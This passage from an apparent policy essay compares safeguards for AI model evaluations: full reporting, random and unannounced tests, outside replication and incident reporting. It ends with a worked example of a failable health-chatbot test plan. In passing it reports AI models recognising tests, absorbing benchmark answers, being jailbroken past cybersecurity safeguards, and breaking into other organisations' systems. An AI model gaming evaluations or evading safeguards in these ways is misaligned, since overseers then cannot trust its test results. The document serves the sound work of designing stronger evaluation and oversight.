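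Health software vendors also choose and pay their certification bodies, so the experiment supports assigning those bodies at random and having a second laboratory repeat some of their tests. The second laboratory would need to vary the test, because eClinicalWorks passed a repeat test that used the same 16 drugs. But these changes would have done little to improve real-world test plans, because the certification bodies only checked that the plans were complete.

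This lesson applies less directly to AI evaluators. Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, so a large gap between two readings suggests that someone cheated or was careless. But two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because they gave it different tools. Random assignment also requires more than a handful of qualified evaluators.

Numbers matter for repeat checks too. An auditor who files ten false readings, each with a 20 percent chance of a repeat, will probably have at least one checked:

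0.8^10 ≈ 11% chance of escaping every check

An AI evaluator who carries out only two large reviews a year would have a 64 percent chance of escaping a repeat check. A regulator would therefore have to repeat most of these reviews, or at least part of each one. Paying evaluators centrally would also leave them dependent on developers for access. METR took no money for its assessment of Anthropic, but it still needed the company's permission.

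### Eight safeguards compared

The table rates the evidence for each safeguard from this experiment, medicines, cars, health software and the AI tests so far.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan before testing | The developer picks an easy test | Reviewers' time and delay | Moderate for medicines, almost none for AI |
| Core measures set by the regulator | Nobody can compare products | Measures go out of date, and developers train for them | Mixed |
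| Minimum sample and pass mark | No result counts as a failure | More trials, and a limit that may seem arbitrary | Strong mathematically, little from practice |
| Reporting of every run | The developer shows only the best result | Low, since records usually exist | Strong |
| Outside replication | The developer's analysis contains errors or omissions | Access, security and skilled staff | Fairly strong |
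| Unannounced tests | The developer prepares for the test | Disruption, and distrust between the parties | Strong for factories, weaker for AI |
| Incident data | The harm is too rare for a test to catch | Privacy, and many false alarms | Moderate |
| Whistleblower protection | The developer hides a known fault | Leaks of real secrets | A few striking cases |

A regulator that can refuse a test plan can block a test that is too easy to pass. Publishing the plan in advance can't do this by itself, and AI developers rarely do even that. *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes pre-registration (publishing a method before running the test) as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers commit to a model version, settings and exact prompts, and disclose any pilot tests.

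A three-month approval review would be impractical for a model that the developer replaces after four months. One solution is a standing plan, in which the regulator approves a test method once and the developer applies it to every release. Only changes to the method need another review.

If the core measures are a fixed public test, developers may build their software to pass it, as the hardcoded drug codes showed, and AI models can absorb the answers from their training data even if nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks. A regulator can publish what it will measure and how it will score the answers, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. It should also keep the core set small, because a developer that spends its whole budget on the regulator's questions will not look for the faults that only it suspects.

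Reporting every run is probably the most useful safeguard for the effort it takes. The antidepressant trials and Chatbot Arena both show how misleading a selection of honest results can be, and developers already store records of their tests. The main risk is that developers who must publish everything will test less. To limit this, a regulator could require full results for tests in the approved plan but only a count of informal experiments.

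The reports also need to state how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI, AISI found that a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by up to 59 percent when it could process 100 million tokens (chunks of text) instead of 10 million. A developer that stopped at 10 million could report its results accurately and still make the model look much less dangerous than it is.

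Unannounced tests worked in Gujarat because the plants didn't know which readings the colleges would repeat. An AI test has to be unpredictable to the company and hard for the model to distinguish from ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments that the company can't observe, so its staff couldn't prepare for particular questions. Because the model may still detect a test, an outsider should also draw a random sample of records from ordinary use. This would expose users' conversations to more people, so someone would first have to remove names and other identifying details.

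Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal problems that planned tests miss. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 *Science* article, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what happened. Compulsory incident reports would help, and they would be much more useful if regulators also knew how much the systems were used.

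A company that hides a fault won't report it, so incident-reporting rules depend partly on insiders. Whistleblowers started two of the three big health software fraud cases, but their rewards depended on federal money, which cases about AI models will often not involve. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected reporting channels and bounties for employees who reveal that a company has withheld information from auditors. When the information could help someone misuse a model, reporting it to a regulator would be less risky than disclosing it to the press.

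### The debate over outside evaluation

Developers accept outside assessment but want to control it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes it as a complement to internal testing "where appropriate", with developers deciding when and how deeply to involve assessors. Developers can defend this position on grounds of expertise, security and speed.

Developers' best argument for designing their own tests is their expertise. An AI model's performance depends heavily on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry. An outsider who uses a poor harness may conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when a skilled attacker could make it do so. Most expertise in the safety of leading models is inside the companies, according to a Fortune (2026) article that nonetheless favours independent verification.

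But this is an argument for helping outsiders, which OpenAI says it does by sharing guidance and, where needed, models' reasoning records. OpenAI also gives an example of outsiders contributing, in which AISI's testers built their own harness and found one attack method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied.

Outside access also poses security risks. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, warned that it can expose trade secrets, weaken controls against misuse and reveal personal data. A stolen model could do more damage than a flawed evaluation. But companies in other industries manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues note that firms planning a merger let a small, separate team read confidential files in a closed environment, and that AI auditors could work on company premises with monitored devices.

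The argument from speed is weaker because developers set their own release dates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to model details and given them very little time. Developers that give outside reviewers so little time can't fairly criticize the reviews as shallow.

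Advocates of outside evaluation want it to depend less on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The second rule would recreate the scepticism that makes disclosure work in economic theory. They also define four levels of assurance, ranging from the best current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two aren't yet feasible.

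Researchers who work without a company's invitation need protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and cites a proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a "safe harbour" for good-faith research. This would place little burden on developers, provided that it didn't also protect people who merely call themselves researchers.

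Outside evaluators have serious weaknesses of their own. Some of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. The paper openly acknowledges auditing failures elsewhere, including at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed or tolerated enormous frauds. Most of the recent evaluations listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the developer, and an evaluator that offends a partner may lose access to the next model. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also faced political criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

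In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This should improve access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication soon followed. Even with full access, evaluators who cannot publish their findings help the company but not the public.

Companies and policymakers may also fail to act on good outside findings. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a slightly broader set of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

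Companies probably respond more often than these figures show, because they may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention to it. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. Still, outsiders who can't tell whether a company has fixed a fault can't assume that the evaluation made the product safer. The Gujarat plants that cleaned up were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator, and AI developers have had much less to fear from regulators than those plants did.

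From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A California law of September 2026 sets up official recognition for evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. The Illinois law is more likely to produce evidence that a developer would have preferred to avoid. Its value will depend on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may publish.

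### Rewriting a vague plan so that it could fail

Suppose a company's general chatbot answers many health questions, and the company submits this test plan: "We will test the model on a broad range of medical questions and review its answers for safety. We expect harmful answers to be rare." Like many real-world test plans for records software, it describes a method and an expected outcome, and no result could contradict it. A version that the model could fail might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

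| Element | Rewritten plan |
|---|---|
| Population | Health questions that adults asked the chatbot in English over the past three months, without identifying details |
| Sample | 1,000 questions, which an outside body draws at random after the company has fixed the model version |
| Harmful answer | One that, if the user followed it, could plausibly cause an injury needing treatment or delay urgent care |
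| Pass mark | At most 4 harmful answers |
| Graders | Two physicians for each answer, whom the outside body chooses and pays and who don't know which model wrote it; a third settles disagreements |
| Check on the graders | 50 extra answers with known dangerous errors, of which the graders must catch at least 45 |
| Reporting | The company publishes the result within 30 days, pass or fail, along with every earlier attempt |
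| After a failure | The model doesn't answer health questions until a new version passes with a new sample |

The first safeguard concerns the population from which the test questions are drawn, because that determines what the result means. If the company wrote the questions, it could ask mostly about easy cases such as colds and sprains. Real questions include ones in which a parent gives a child's weight in pounds when the dose is per kilogram. The model is also less likely to classify real questions as a test. The result would apply only to the version and use tested, so a Spanish-language service would need its own sample.

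The pass mark of 4 needs some explanation. As with records software, 299 trials without a failure would be enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent. That is a cheap test, but it would also fail many good models. The table shows how often a model would pass each version, assuming that the answers are independent and the graders make no mistakes:

| True rate of harmful answers | Passes with 299 answers, none harmful | Passes with 1,000 answers, at most 4 harmful |
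|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

The larger test makes fewer errors of both kinds, passing nearly all models with a harmful-answer rate of 0.2 percent and hardly any with a rate of 1 percent. No statistical test can show whether 0.2 percent is good enough. That rate would mean 20,000 harmful answers in ten million conversations, so the regulator, not the company, should set the limit. The regulator might also compare the chatbot with a nurse's telephone advice line.

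The reporting rule stops the company from secretly repeating the test until the model passes. In ten attempts, each on a new sample, a model with a 1 percent harm rate would have about a 25 percent chance of passing at least once.

Even honest graders can undermine the test by missing errors. If the physicians overlook 30 percent of harmful answers, a model that gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time appears to do so only 0.7 percent of the time, and its chance of passing rises from 3 to 17 percent. The 50 planted answers guard against this. Physicians who miss 30 percent of errors would almost certainly catch fewer than 45 of the 50, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

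If each physician needs five minutes per answer and charges $200 an hour, the grading costs about $35,000:

1,050 answers × 2 physicians × 5 minutes = 175 hours, and 175 × $200 = $35,000

Twenty physicians could finish the work in less than two days. For a large developer, neither the cost nor the delay is a good reason to refuse. A start-up might reasonably ask for a smaller sample. Before its first release, it would have no past conversations to draw from, but it could take questions from another source, such as an advice line, and repeat the test once it had its own users.

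The plan still can't detect very rare harms. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 answer in 100,000 is deadly, the graders would have to read about 300,000 answers and find no deadly ones, which would cost roughly $10 million. The company would do better to pay physicians to spend a few weeks trying to provoke deadly answers about overdoses, drug interactions and chest pain. It would have to report those results separately, because the questions would be much harder than users' usual questions. After release, it would also need a way for doctors and poison centres to report patients who had followed the chatbot's advice.
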